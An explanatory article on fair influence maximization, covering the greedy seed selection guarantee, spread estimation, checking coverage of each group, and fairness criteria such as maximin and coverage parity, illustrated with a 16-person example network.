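# Fair influence maximization: choosing whom to inform first so that information reaches every group

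## How information spreads from chosen people, and how greedy selection picks them

Influence maximization is the problem of choosing a few people in a social network to inform directly, so that word of mouth carries the information to as many others as possible. Domingos and Richardson posed it in 2001 for marketing, where a company has a limited number of free samples and wants to give them to customers whose friends, and friends' friends, will follow their example. Public-health programmes face the same choice. In *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019) study HIV prevention among homeless young people, where there are too few social workers to talk to everyone, so the programme relies on some of the young people to tell the rest. On real networks from this setting, they found that standard methods often neglected the smaller groups, which contribute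 less to the total. Fair influence maximization means trying to choose the first people so that the information reaches every group, including small and poorly connected ones.

### The problem and the cascade

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) gave the problem its current form in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*. In a network of n people, each tie has a probability that one person will pass the information to the other. Whoever runs the campaign has a budget of k people to inform directly, called seed nodes or seeds. For a seed set S, the total spread σ(S) is the expected number of people who have the information at the end, including the seeds. The task is to find a set of k people that maximizes σ(S).

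The most common model of how information spreads from the seeds to everyone else is the independent cascade, which runs in steps. At step 0, only the seeds have the information. Anyone who learns it in one step gets a single chance, in the next step, to inform each contact who does not yet have it. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Nobody forgets the information, and the cascade ends at the first step in which no one new learns it.

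A small example network has sixteen people, twelve in group A and four in group B. In group A, the hub A1 has six contacts and the hub A2 has four. In group B, B1 has two contacts and B2 has none. There are no other ties, so the network has four separate clusters, one of which is B2 alone. Ties work in both directions, p is 0.5 throughout, and the budget k is 2.

Suppose the only seed is one of A1's six contacts. At step 1 this person tries to inform A1, with an even chance of success. If that works, A1 tries each of the other five contacts at step 2. Suppose three of these attempts succeed and two fail. At step 3 the three newcomers have nobody left to tell, since their only contact is A1, and A1 has used up its chances. The cascade stops with five people informed. If the first attempt had failed, it would have stopped with one. The average over all possible runs is 2.75, which is the sum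 of 1 for the seed, 0.5 for A1, and 0.25 for each of the other five, since reaching them takes two successful attempts in a row.

The spread from seeding a hub is easier to calculate because every contact is one step away. A1 reaches itself and, on average, half of its six contacts, so its total spread is 4. The same calculation gives a total spread of 3 for A2, 2 for B1, and 1 for the isolated B2.

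The probabilities are inputs to the model, and they are usually guesses. Kempe and colleagues did not try to infer them from data in their experiments. For the independent cascade, they gave every tie the same probability, testing 1% and 10%.

### Tossing the coins in advance

σ is hard to reason about directly because the cascade unfolds differently depending on who tries whom and when. Kempe and colleagues got around this by deciding the result of every possible attempt before the cascade starts. Each attempt is like tossing a coin that comes up heads with probability p, and tossing it in advance makes no difference to the outcome. A tie is live if its coin came up heads and blocked otherwise. A person ends up informed exactly when a path of live ties leads to them from some seed.

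One coin is enough for a two-way tie with the same p in both directions, because only the person who hears first needs to try to inform the other. The example network has twelve ties, so the coins can fall in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, all equally likely at p = 0.5. Total spread is the average number of people the seeds can reach across these 4,096 live-edge graphs.

Once all the coins have been flipped, nothing else is random, which makes two facts about σ easy to prove. The easier one is that σ is monotone, meaning that adding a seed never lowers it, because everyone who was reachable before is still reachable.

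The other is that σ is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. A seed adds no more to a larger seed set than to a smaller one contained in it. In symbols, whenever S ⊆ T and v is a person outside T,

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

To see why, fix one outcome of the coins and let R(v) be the set of people whom v can reach along live ties. A seed set S reaches the union of the sets R(u) for all u in S, so adding v to S adds only the people in R(v) who are not already in that union. The union for T contains the union for S, so v adds no more people to T than to S. The inequality therefore holds for each outcome of the coins. It also holds for σ, because σ is the average of the numbers reached in each outcome, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, and no probability is negative.

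In the example network, returns can diminish steeply. One of A1's contacts adds 2.75 if there are no seeds yet, but only 0.5 if A1 is already a seed. The gain drops because A1 would have informed that contact half the time anyway, and A1 already tries to inform everyone the contact could have reached through A1.

The same proof works when we count only the people in one group, and much of fair influence maximization depends on this. Let σ(S; C) be the expected number of people informed within a group C. A new seed v adds the part of R(v) ∩ C that the existing seeds do not reach, and this part can only shrink as the seed set grows. The spread within any one group is therefore monotone and submodular too. Rui, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint*. It also follows from a remark in Kempe, Kleinberg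 and Tardos (2015), the longer journal version of the original work, that the proof carries over word for word when people have non-negative weights. In this case, members of C have weight 1 and everyone else has weight 0. However, the lowest coverage among several groups is not submodular, which causes much of the later difficulty.

### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Finding the best seed set is NP-hard, so no efficient method for every network exists unless a great many other problems thought to be intractable are easy as well. Trying all the sets is hopeless beyond small cases. Greedy selection is the obvious shortcut:

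1. Start with no seeds.
2. For every person who is not yet a seed, work out how much adding them would raise the total spread.
3. Add the person with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k seeds.

In the example network, with k = 2, the gains are as follows.

| Candidate | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2, with A1 a seed |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | already a seed |
| A2 | 3 | 3 |
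| each contact of A1 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| each contact of A2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| B1 | 2 | 2 |
| each contact of B1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| B2 | 1 | 1 |

Round 1 goes to A1 and round 2 to A2, for a total spread of 7.

An early greedy pick can prevent a better combination later, but submodularity limits the loss. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher showed in 1978 that for any monotone submodular function that is zero on the empty set, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value.

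The proof is short; *The Cost of Consistency* (2024) sets out the inequalities in roughly this way. Let O be a best set of k seeds and let Sᵢ be the greedy set after i picks. Imagine adding all of O to the greedy set Sᵢ₋₁. By monotonicity the result is worth at least σ(O). By submodularity, the members of O, added one after another, contribute no more in total than the sum of what each would add to Sᵢ₋₁ alone. There are at most k of them, and none adds more than the next greedy pick does, because the greedy rule chose that pick for having the largest gain. Therefore

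σ(O) − σ(Sᵢ₋₁) ≤ k · [σ(Sᵢ) − σ(Sᵢ₋₁)].

In other words, each greedy pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum. The gap starts at σ(O), so after k picks it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · σ(O). Since (1 − 1/k)ᵏ is never larger than 1/e, the k picks together reach at least (1 − 1/e) · σ(O).

For small budgets the bound is better than 63%. With k = 2 it is 1 − (1/2)² = 75%, so greedy selection is guaranteed at least three quarters of the optimum in the example network, where it finds the optimum. The same reasoning applies when the greedy set is larger than the set it is compared with. Krause and Golovin's survey *Submodular Function Maximization* shows that ℓ greedy picks reach at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of the best that k seeds can do. A campaign with twice as many seeds is therefore guaranteed at least 86% of the best result for the original number.

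Spread within a single group is also submodular, so greedy selection aimed at that group has the same 63% guarantee. Rui and colleagues use greedy selection this way and point out that the best seeds for a group may be people outside it.

In general, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible spread. The 2015 journal version by Kempe and colleagues proves this by encoding a problem called maximum coverage, which asks for the k sets, out of many overlapping ones, that together contain as many elements as possible. The encoded network has one person for each set and a large crowd of identical people for each element. One-way ties that never fail run from each set's person to everyone in the crowds for that set's elements. Choosing seeds that inform many people then amounts to choosing sets that cover many elements, and beating 1 − 1/e on maximum coverage was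 already known to be NP-hard. The construction needs one-way ties. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (Seddighin, 2026) notes that Khanna and Lucier showed an efficient algorithm can get strictly above 1 − 1/e in undirected networks.

The guarantee is only a lower bound, so it does not show whether greedy selection beats picking the most popular people. Kempe and colleagues tested this on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authorship. Under the linear threshold model, in which people adopt something once enough of their contacts have, greedy selection informed about 18% more people than choosing those with the most ties, and over 40% more than choosing those with the shortest average distance to everybody else. Greedy selection did better because well-connected physicists tend to be connected to one another, so a second seed in the same cluster mostly reaches people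 whom the first would have reached anyway. Under the independent cascade with p = 10%, this overlap was so large that, beyond twelve seeds, choosing people at random informed more people than either of the other two rules.

### Estimating a spread that nobody can compute exactly

Greedy selection requires computing σ(S) for many sets S. This is easy in the example network because only one path connects any two people. In a network with loops, information can reach someone by several routes that share some ties, so the probabilities no longer combine simply. Chen, Wang and Wang (2010) proved in *Scalable Influence Maximization for Prevalent Viral Marketing in Large-Scale Social Networks* that computing σ(S) exactly is #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, while NP problems involve deciding whether a solution exists. Counting is generally believed to be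 much harder.

Their proof reduces a known counting problem to two computations of spread. In a network with m one-way ties, the problem is to count the sub-networks in which a path leads from person s to person t, where each sub-network keeps some ties and drops the rest. This problem is #P-complete. If every tie has probability 1/2, each sub-network is equally likely to be the live-edge graph. The proof compares the total spread from s before and after adding one extra person, whom t always informs. The spread increases by exactly the probability that t hears, and multiplying this probability by 2ᵐ gives the count. A fast way to compute spread exactly would therefore also be a fast way to count these sub-networks. Požar (2026), in *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization*, shows that computing spread exactly is already hard when the cascade stops after three steps, but takes time proportional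 only to the size of the network when it stops after two.

So people estimate the expected number of people reached. The direct way is to simulate the spread many times, tossing all the coins and counting whom the seeds reach in each run, and then average the counts. For the seed A1 in the example network, the count in a single run ranges from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, and the average of 10,000 runs will typically be within about 0.01 of the true value, 4.

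It is less clear how many runs are enough on a real network. The 2015 version by Kempe and colleagues proves that on the order of (n²/ε²) · ln(1/δ) runs give an estimate within a factor of 1 ± ε with probability 1 − δ. For their network of physicists and an error of 10%, this means billions of runs for every seed set considered. They used 10,000 and found the quality comparable to that from 300,000 or more. The bound is so large because it has to cover the worst case, in which the spread is tiny compared with n. When greedy selection uses estimates instead of exact values, its guarantee falls from 1 − 1/e to 1 − 1/e − ε, where ε can be made as small as desired with more runs.

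Chen and colleagues reported that in 2010, simulation-based greedy selection took hours to find 50 seeds in a network of 15,000 people, even after a trick by Leskovec and colleagues had made it up to 700 times faster. The trick, often called lazy evaluation or CELF, doesn't reduce the quality of the selection. It works because submodularity makes a person's gain from an earlier round an upper limit on their gain now. In round 2 of the example, the algorithm starts with the candidate whose old gain was highest, A2, and finds that the gain is still 3. Every other old gain is 2.75 or less, so nobody else can win, and the round takes one evaluation instead of fifteen.

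A more thorough remedy, introduced by Borgs and colleagues in 2014, runs the cascade backwards. It picks one person uniformly at random, the target, and traces who could have informed them. It tosses the coin for each tie leading to the target, follows the live ties back, and repeats this for each person it reaches until it finds no one new. The people found, including the target, form a reverse-reachable set. For example, if the target is one of A1's contacts, half the time the tie to A1 is blocked and the set contains only the target. Otherwise it also contains A1 and, on average, half of the other five contacts.

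Everything rests on one identity. For any seed set S,

probability that a random reverse-reachable set contains a member of S = σ(S) / n.

Zhang (2026), in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*, gives a short proof. For any fixed outcome of the coins, the reverse-reachable set contains a seed exactly when the seeds reach the target. Since the target is uniformly random, this happens with probability equal to the number of people reached divided by n. Averaging over the coins gives the expected spread divided by n. In the example network, each set should contain A1 or A2 with probability 7/16, so about 700 of 1,600 sets will, and 16 × 700/1,600 equals the total spread of 7.

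This improves on simulation because the sets do not depend on S, so the same collection can score every possible seed set. Choosing seeds then becomes a maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to find k people who together appear in as many of the sets as possible. Greedy selection does this quickly by repeatedly choosing the person who appears in the most remaining sets and removing those sets.

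The method also works for individual groups. If targets are drawn only from group C, the same argument shows that the probability that a reverse-reachable set hits S is σ(S; C) divided by the size of C. Rui and colleagues store reverse-reachable sets for each group and use them to estimate how well any seed set serves that group.

For a decade, the running time of methods with a guarantee grew in proportion to the budget k. Borgs and colleagues first announced a running time nearly proportional to the size of the network, whatever the budget, but later corrected it; the 2015 article by Kempe and colleagues still quotes the uncorrected figure. The factor k arose because the estimates must be accurate for all of the roughly nᵏ possible seed sets at once, which takes more samples. Two papers of September 2026 independently removed this factor. Seddighin picks seeds in phases and draws fresh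 samples in each, using only those that the seeds chosen so far have missed. Zhang, who developed the result in exchanges with the AI model GPT-6 Astra ultra, gives a small fraction of the seed places to people drawn at random, with a preference for those with many incoming ties. A backward search can stop as soon as it meets one of these people, whose ties would have taken longest to explore. Both methods keep the guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε. The improvement matters little for a campaign with two or ten seeds, but for one with a thousand seeds in a network of a million people, the old factor was a thousand.

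Other methods approximate the chances with formulas instead of sampling. They have no comparable guarantee, but they can be very good. Across 263 combinations of network and budget, with up to 2.39 million people, the seeds from one of Požar's approximations fell a median of 0.644% short of the best result by any method. These figures don't show whether a small shortfall in the total is also small for every group.

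### Groups, coverage and the result in the example network

Measuring how information is distributed requires defining the groups. Tsang and colleagues let the groups be any sets of people that together include everyone, such as ethnicities or genders, and allow a person to belong to several. Rui and colleagues require that groups do not overlap, as in the example network. Under either definition, the group coverage of a group C is the expected share of its members who are informed by the end of the cascade, or σ(S; C) divided by the number of people in C. The coverage gap is the highest group coverage minus the lowest. It is the simplest measure of disparity, though some other definitions of fairness accept a gap.

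A group's coverage is the fraction of its members who hear the information, averaged over cascades. A coverage of one half can mean that about half the group hears in every cascade, or that everyone hears in half the cascades and no one hears in the others.

Greedy selection in the example network chose A1 and A2. Together they inform 7 people in expectation, 4 in the first cluster and 3 in the second, all of them in group A. The coverage of group A is therefore 7/12, or about 58%. The coverage of group B is 0, because it contains no seed and no tie leads into it from outside. The coverage gap is also 7/12. Someone who looked only at the coverage of the whole population, 7/16 or about 44%, could not tell that a quarter of the population had no chance of being informed.

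Greedy selection made no mistake here. The clusters are separate, the best seed in each is its hub, and a second seed in a cluster whose hub is already a seed adds only half a person. No pair of seeds can therefore beat the hubs of the two largest clusters, so 7 is the maximum, and an exact algorithm would choose the same two people. With a third seed, greedy selection would have chosen B1 next, for a gain of 2.

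## Checking whether plain greedy selection leaves a group behind

In the example network the disparity is easy to see, because no tie leads from group A to group B. Real networks have too many ties for that, so anyone choosing seeds, or judging someone else's choice, has to measure it. The check needs the network, a value for p and a list of who belongs to which group:

1. Fix the groups before looking at any results.
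2. Run plain greedy selection with the campaign's own budget, and with its deadline if it has one.
3. Simulate many new cascades from the chosen seeds. In each, count how many members of every group hear the information.
4. Report each group's coverage with a 95% interval, then the lowest coverage and the coverage gap.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times. Greedy selection relies on random estimates, so it may choose different seeds next time.

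Deciding which groups to compare takes the most judgement. Suppose a town has two regions and two ethnicities, with 100 people in each of the four combinations. The seeds reach 40% of one ethnicity in the north, 40% of the other in the south, and nobody else. Coverage is then 20% in each region and each ethnicity, so the coverage gap is zero for both attributes, even though half the town belongs to a combination that the seeds don't reach at all. The check should therefore measure coverage for each ethnicity within each region, as well as for each attribute alone.

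The cascades in step 3 have to be new because greedy selection picked the seeds that did best in the old ones, and those seeds did best partly by luck. Reusing the old cascades would overstate how far the information spreads.

Step 4 includes both the lowest coverage and the gap because either one alone can miss a problem. *On the Fairness of Time-Critical Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (Ali, Babaei and colleagues, 2019) uses the same gap measure and gives an example with 38 people, 26 in one group and 12 in the other. With two seeds and p = 0.7, the seeds with the highest total spread within four steps reach 44% of the larger group and 8% of the smaller. If the information is useful only within two steps, the figures are 36% and 0%. The gap is 36 percentage points in both cases, so only the lowest coverage shows that the smaller group gets nothing in the second.

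### Why small groups need more simulation

Averaging over R cascades divides the noise of a single cascade by √R. Small groups start with more noise because each member is a larger share of the group. Group B in the example network is a third the size of group A. If the seeds were A1 and B1, coverage in a single cascade would typically differ from its mean by about 10 percentage points for group A (mean 33%) and 18 points for group B (mean 50%). A 95% interval of ±1 point would then take about 400 cascades for group A and 1,200 for group B.

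Coverage can be harder to estimate for tightly knit groups. If nearly all members hear the information or nearly all miss it, the group's coverage in one cascade is close to 0 or 1, however many members it has. The interval should therefore be based on the variation between simulated cascades, not on a formula that treats members as independent.

A group with zero coverage in simulation may still be reachable. If nobody in the group hears the information in 200 cascades, the chance that a cascade reaches anyone there could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 cascades with the same result, the limit is 0.3%. If no path of ties leads from any seed to the group, as with group B, its coverage is exactly zero and no simulation is needed.

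Reverse-reachable sets have the same weakness if their targets are drawn from the whole population, because a group with 1% of the people then supplies only about 100 of 10,000 targets. Drawing a fixed number of targets from each group solves this.

Noise also inflates the gap. Even if six groups have the same true coverage, the highest estimate will be above the lowest, and with few cascades it may be far above. A gap is weak evidence of unequal coverage unless it is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the groups' estimates.

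### Three causes, separated in the example network

Plain greedy selection ignores group labels and passes over people who would add little to the total. It can therefore pass over most of a group if the group is small, its members have few ties, or it has few ties to other groups. The table shows the results of rerunning greedy selection with two seeds after changing one of these conditions at a time in the example network.

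| Change to the network | Seeds | Coverage of group A | Coverage of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A1 and A2 | 58% | 0% |
| Three more people join group B, all contacts of B1 | A1 and B1 | 33% | 50% |
| All four people in group B have ties to one another | A1 and anyone in B | 33% | 81% |
| A1 and B1 have a tie | A1 and A2 | 58% | 25% |

Plain greedy selection maximizes the total number of people reached, and a small group can add only a few people to that total. In the original network, choosing B1 as the second seed would raise group B's coverage by 50 percentage points, while choosing A2 raises group A's coverage by only 25. Greedy selection still chooses A2 because it adds three people and B1 would add only two. If B1 had three more contacts, it would add 3.5 people and be chosen second instead.

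Even at its size, group B would not be excluded if its four members all had ties to one another. Information could then take several routes, so a seed there would reach each of the others with probability 0.75 and be worth 3.25 people, more than A2. In the actual network, the group has so few ties that no seed there is worth more than 2.

The last row concerns homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. In the example network, every tie is within a group. A single tie between the hubs A1 and B1 would raise the share of group B reached from 0% to 25%, even without a seed in that group. But it would also reduce the number of people B1 could add as a second seed from two to one, because A1 might inform B1's cluster anyway. Ties between groups therefore help information reach a small group, but can make that group less likely to get a seed.

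### Studies that vary the causes separately

Ali and colleagues tested plain greedy selection on a synthetic network of 500 people, 70% of them in the majority, with 30 seeds and p = 0.05. The chance of a tie was 2.5% between two people in the same group and 0.1% between two people in different groups. Greedy selection reached 30% of the majority and 2% of the minority. The gap was larger when the groups were more unequal in size and when ties between them were rarer.

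This design does not fully separate size from sparseness, since making a group smaller also makes it sparser. Because every pair within a group has the same chance of a tie, a member of the larger group can expect about nine contacts within that group, and a member of the smaller group about four.

Anwar, Saveski and Roy (2021), in *Balanced Influence Maximization in the Presence of Homophily*, varied homophily and group size independently. They generated networks of up to 20,000 people, a few of whom had very many ties, and chose 200 seeds by greedy selection. They then compared the number of majority members reached with the number that would match the majority's share of the population. Without homophily, there was no surplus of majority members on average, even when the majority made up 80% of the population. There was also no surplus when the groups were the same size, however strong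 the homophily. When the majority made up 60% or more, even mild homophily produced a surplus, which grew as homophily or the majority's share increased.

The two results of no surplus are weak evidence about any single network, because both are averages over many. In the networks without homophily, group labels were random and so unrelated to position. In the networks with equal groups, both groups formed ties by the same rule, so either was equally likely to have an advantage. The average surplus therefore had to be close to zero in both cases, even if every network favoured one group. Equal group sizes don't guarantee equal treatment in the one network a checker has.

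One region of Pokec, a Slovak social network, has equal numbers of men and women. Men there have 13.8 contacts on average and women 13.7. In *Fairness of Information Flow in Social Networks*, Jalali, Chen and colleagues (2023) simulated information starting from each person in turn and found that it passed between two men about 16% more often than between two women.

Homophily can affect whom people persuade as well as whom they connect with. When Anwar and colleagues made people more likely to inform members of their own group, the majority's surplus grew. They also studied the Twitter followers of four companies' careers accounts, where the information might be a job advertisement. Among the 13,688 followers of Bank of America's account, 77% of them men, the seeds with the widest reach informed 601 people, or about 4.9% of the men and 2.7% of the women. The 601 included 52 more men than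 a proportional share. The network itself was only slightly homophilous, and the disparity depended on a preference for passing information to one's own gender, which the study assumed but did not measure.

A check is valid only for the p, budget and deadline that it used, because changing any of them can change the gap. Ali and colleagues found larger gaps at lower values of p, while Anwar and colleagues found that the majority's surplus grew with p. These findings are compatible because the gap is a difference between shares, while the surplus is a number of people, which tends to rise as more people hear. A larger budget widened the gap in Ali and colleagues' synthetic network and among Rice University students on Facebook, whom they grouped by age. Among the students, a longer deadline also widened the gap, the opposite of what the 38-person example would suggest. Ali and colleagues attribute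 this to the larger, better-connected group making more use of the extra time.

When seeds are chosen greedily, it is hard to tell how much of a gap between groups comes from the choice of seeds and how much from the network. Wang, Varol and Eliassi-Rad (2021), in *Information Access Equality on Network Generative Models*, placed ten seeds at random in networks of 5,000 people and varied only the minority's share of the seeds. In their model, informed people keep trying to pass the information on, so both groups eventually hear it equally, but one may hear it earlier. When the minority had less than 30% of the seeds, the majority led at first in every type of network. The lead lasted longest under homophily, and extra ties between the groups shortened it. When the minority had more than 70% of the seeds, it led at first. But the majority overtook it in some networks if information passed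 less easily between groups than within them, so even a large share of the seeds did not remove the effect of network structure.

Very strong hubs helped the groups become equal sooner when one informed contact was enough, but delayed equality when people needed a certain share of their contacts to be informed first. A check that uses the independent cascade may therefore be misleading if the campaign promotes a habit that people adopt only after several friends have.

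*Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (2026) splits the expected gap in coverage between groups into a part due to the allocation of seeds and a part due to the network. The split is exact for seeding that ignores the network, in a model where the effects of seeds add up. Because of the network part, groups with equal shares of the seeds can still have unequal coverage. Greedy selection uses the network, so the exact split does not apply to it.

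Homophily also reduces the value of seeds in a minority. *Effects of higher-order interactions and homophily on information access inequality* (2025) models networks in which one tie can join several people, as a meeting does. With homophily, information took longer to reach a given share of the population when it started in the minority than when it started in the majority. Minority seeds are therefore at a disadvantage whenever there is a deadline.

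Most of these simulations give both groups the same degree of homophily, but real groups may differ. The survey *FairSNA* (Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy, 2022) cites Instagram data in which men's ties were much more homophilous than women's.

### Isolation, segregation and coincidence

Once the check has found a gap, the pattern of ties helps explain it. Jalali and colleagues average the flow of information over all pairs of people within each group and all pairs between groups. They compare networks of 20 people, half red and half blue, at p = 0.5. In one network, information passed between two red people 5% of the time and between two blue people 23% of the time, so the red people were isolated from one another. In another, information passed 21% and 25% of the time within the two groups but only 10% of the time between them, so the groups were segregated.

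One good seed can inform many members of a group that is segregated but well connected inside, while each seed in an internally isolated group informs few others. Group B is both segregated and internally isolated.

How information flow is measured can change whether a group appears to be left behind. Among co-authors in parallel computing, Jalali and colleagues first counted how many times information would arrive by different routes. By this measure, the flow between men was more than six times the flow between women, largely because of one cluster of 38 men and one woman who had all written with one another. When they simulated whether the information arrived at all, the flow was equal for men and women. Coverage depends on whether people hear the information, so a checker should rely on simulated cascades.

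A few people in key positions can also produce a gap by coincidence. To test for this, Jalali and colleagues kept each network as it was, shuffled the group labels among its members 1,000 times, and measured unfairness again by counting routes. In five networks of computer scientists grouped by gender, between 11% and 54% of the shuffles produced more unfairness than the real labels. In the Pokec networks, at most 3.8% did, and in a network of liberal and conservative blogs, none did.

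The same test works for a set of seeds. It takes little computation because plain greedy selection ignores labels, so the seeds stay the same after each shuffle and the checker can reuse the simulated cascades. In the example network, there are 1,820 ways to give the label B to four of the sixteen people, and only the actual one produces a gap as large as 7/12, so the gap is not an accident of labelling. If many shuffles had matched it, group B would still have heard nothing, but the likely explanation would be the position of a few individuals rather than a general division between the groups.

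A campaign can also look for disparities in access before choosing any seeds. *Promoting Fairness in Information Access within Social Networks* (2025) treats each tie as an electrical resistor and calculates the resistance between each member of a group and everyone else. A group with a higher average has poorer access. The measure needs a connected network, since the resistance between separate clusters is infinite. It can warn of a disparity, but it doesn't replace checking the greedy selection itself, because it doesn't consider which seeds the campaign will use.

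### What the check found among homeless young people and in Antelope Valley

Tsang and colleagues ran the check on four networks of homeless young people in a major US city, the setting for the HIV prevention work. Each network had 60 to 70 members. The researchers grouped them separately by birth sex, gender identity, race and sexual orientation, with two to six groups per attribute. They ran every method 30 times on each network with p = 0.1 and 15 seeds, and calculated 95% intervals by resampling the results.

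Greedy selection had the lowest minimum coverage of the three methods compared. When groups were defined by sexual orientation, the worst-off group's coverage was close to zero, although the seeds alone made up more than a fifth of each network. In one run a minority group received a single seed, and in all the others it received none. At p = 0.1, someone with two seeds among their contacts would hear directly from at least one of them 19% of the time, so the members of this group must have had few ties to the seeds. A checker should also look at separate runs, because a campaign uses only one set of seeds, and here nearly every set would have left the group out.

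Tsang and colleagues also measured disparity against diversity constraints, which require that each group be reached at least as well as it could be on its own with its proportional share of the seeds. Greedy selection fell short of these constraints by the widest margin. An algorithm designed to meet them cut the average shortfall by about 55–65%, with a small loss of total spread. Much of the disparity in these networks was therefore avoidable. When the researchers considered race and birth sex together, the shortfall was somewhat larger than for either attribute alone.

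Their other experiment used 20 synthetic networks of 500 people, which model an obesity prevention programme in the Antelope Valley region of California. Each person has a region, an ethnicity, an age and a gender, and people with similar attributes are more likely to have ties. With 25 seeds (5% of the population) and groups based on both region and ethnicity, greedy selection missed one of the groups entirely in every run. Because this homophily is built into the networks, the experiment cannot establish how common such exclusion is in real towns.

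### When greedy selection does no harm

In the same synthetic networks, greedy selection treated men and women about equally. It fell only very slightly short of the diversity constraints for gender, and it covered the less-reached gender slightly better than the method designed to raise the lowest coverage did. Tsang and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of genders in the networks. When there is no real disparity to correct, greedy selection has the advantage of solving an easier problem.

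This finding gives no reason to replace the greedy seeds as far as gender is concerned. It does not carry over to other attributes, since a group based on region and ethnicity heard nothing in the same networks. A different budget or value of p requires a new check.

The intervals also have to be narrow enough to rule out a gap that would matter. If one group's coverage is 20%, with an interval from 5% to 35%, and another's is 30%, the checker has not shown that the first group is doing as well as the second, and should run more cascades before deciding. If the intervals are narrow and a gap remains, whether it is acceptable depends on what the campaign owes each group, and more simulation will not settle that.

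## Deciding what counts as a fair spread

Greedy selection in the example network reaches 58% of group A and nobody in group B. Someone who calls this unfair could mean that the information should reach at least some of group B, that it should reach the same share of both groups, that it should reach at least as many people in group B as the group could reach alone, or that one of the seeds should come from group B. Researchers have turned each of these ideas into a formula, and the formulas often lead to different seeds.

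The names of these criteria vary more than their formulas. In *A Unifying Framework for Fairness-Aware Influence Maximization*, Farnadi, Babaki and Gendreau (2020) use "equality" for proportional seed quotas and "equity" for equal coverage. Most other papers call equal coverage demographic parity, but some have used that name for maximin, so it is safer to compare results by formula than by name.

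### Raising the lowest coverage

Maximin means choosing the k seeds that make the lowest group coverage as high as possible:

maximize, over seed sets S of size k, the minimum over groups C of σ(S; C) / |C|.

If several seed sets tie, Tsang and colleagues take the one with the highest total spread.

In the example network, two seeds in the same group would reach no one in the other, so each group needs one. The best single seed for group A is A1, which reaches 4 of its 12 people, so the minimum coverage cannot exceed 1/3 whichever seed is chosen in group B. B1 and its two contacts would each give group B more than 1/3, so they tie, and B1 is chosen because it gives the largest total spread. Maximin therefore selects A1 and B1, with coverage of 1/3 in group A and 1/2 in group B. Total spread falls from 7 to 6, and group A, which is larger and better connected, now has the lower coverage.

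The moral idea behind maximin comes from John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Tsang and colleagues add a legal idea, disparate impact, which roughly means that a policy is unfair to a group if that group's success rate is much worse than others'. They suggest that maximin may suit governments and community organizations that have to avoid such disparities. But maximin matches disparate impact only loosely, because it considers only the lowest group, while disparate impact compares groups. Becker, D'Angelo and Ghobadi (2023), in *On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization*, point out that maximin ranks coverage of 50% in one group and 100% in the other above coverage of 49.9% in both.

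The main objection to maximin is that any gain for the worst-off group, however small, outweighs any loss to the others. Harvard University's *Challenges in Fairness, Accountability, Transparency in AI for Social Good*, a set of lecture slides, has an example with one seed, ties that always pass information on, and groups of 11 blue, 11 red and 22 green people. The seed with the highest total spread reaches five blue people and four red ones. Maximin moves the seed to a smaller cluster of six blue people, one red and one green. The green group's coverage rises from 0% to 5%, while the red group's falls from 36% to 9%. The gap between the best- and worst-covered groups grows from 45 to 50 percentage points, so maximin can increase inequality.

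Poorly connected groups make this worse, because each seed in them informs few other people. In the networks of homeless young people, Tsang and colleagues found that their maximin algorithm did surprisingly badly at giving each group the spread it could have achieved alone. They suspect it placed seeds in groups where extra seeds achieved very little.

A defender of maximin can reply that having few ties is often part of a group's disadvantage. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* (2024) notes that in a pandemic, socially disadvantaged groups have more difficulty getting money, food and healthcare, partly because they have fewer connections. On this view, a group with few ties needs more seeds because fewer people will pass the information on to it. The reply is strong when the extra seeds reach the group, but weaker in the example from the slides, where one green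 person gains and three red people lose.

### Giving every group the same coverage

Coverage parity requires that

σ(S; C) / |C| = σ(S; D) / |D| for every pair of groups C and D.

Parity within a tolerance δ requires only that the coverage gap be at most δ. The campaign then chooses the seed set with the highest total spread among those that meet this requirement.

Becker and colleagues argue that an algorithm should guarantee fairness to within a limit set in advance, not just try to improve it. Parity also matches what machine learning researchers usually mean by group fairness, which is that a person's chance of a good outcome doesn't depend on their group. Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, connect parity to disparate impact, the legal doctrine that Tsang and colleagues cite for maximin. The doctrine fits parity better, since both compare groups.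 Saxena and colleagues give a reason specific to information: news that reaches groups unequally can be used to manipulate one part of the population or can strengthen echo chambers.

Group A in the example network has three times as many people as group B, so equal coverage means informing three times as many of them. Only the seeds A2 and B2 achieve this exactly. A2 informs three people on average, and B2 informs only itself because it is isolated, so both groups have coverage of 1/4 and the total spread is 4. Exact parity is worse for both groups than seeding A1 and B1, which would give group A coverage of 1/3 and group B coverage of 1/2.

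The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, taking something from the better-off and giving it to nobody is an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find absurd. Exact parity is still better for group B than plain greedy selection, which gives it nothing. The objection is that parity ruled out A1 and B1, even though they were available.

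A tolerance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The table shows the seeds with the highest total spread for different tolerances in the example network.

| Largest gap allowed | Seeds | Coverage of group A | Coverage of group B | Total spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 8.3 points | A2 and B2 | 25% | 25% | 4 |
| 8.3 to 10.4 points | A1 and B2 | 33% | 25% | 5 |
| 10.4 to 16.7 points | A1 and a contact of B1 | 33% | 44% | 5.75 |
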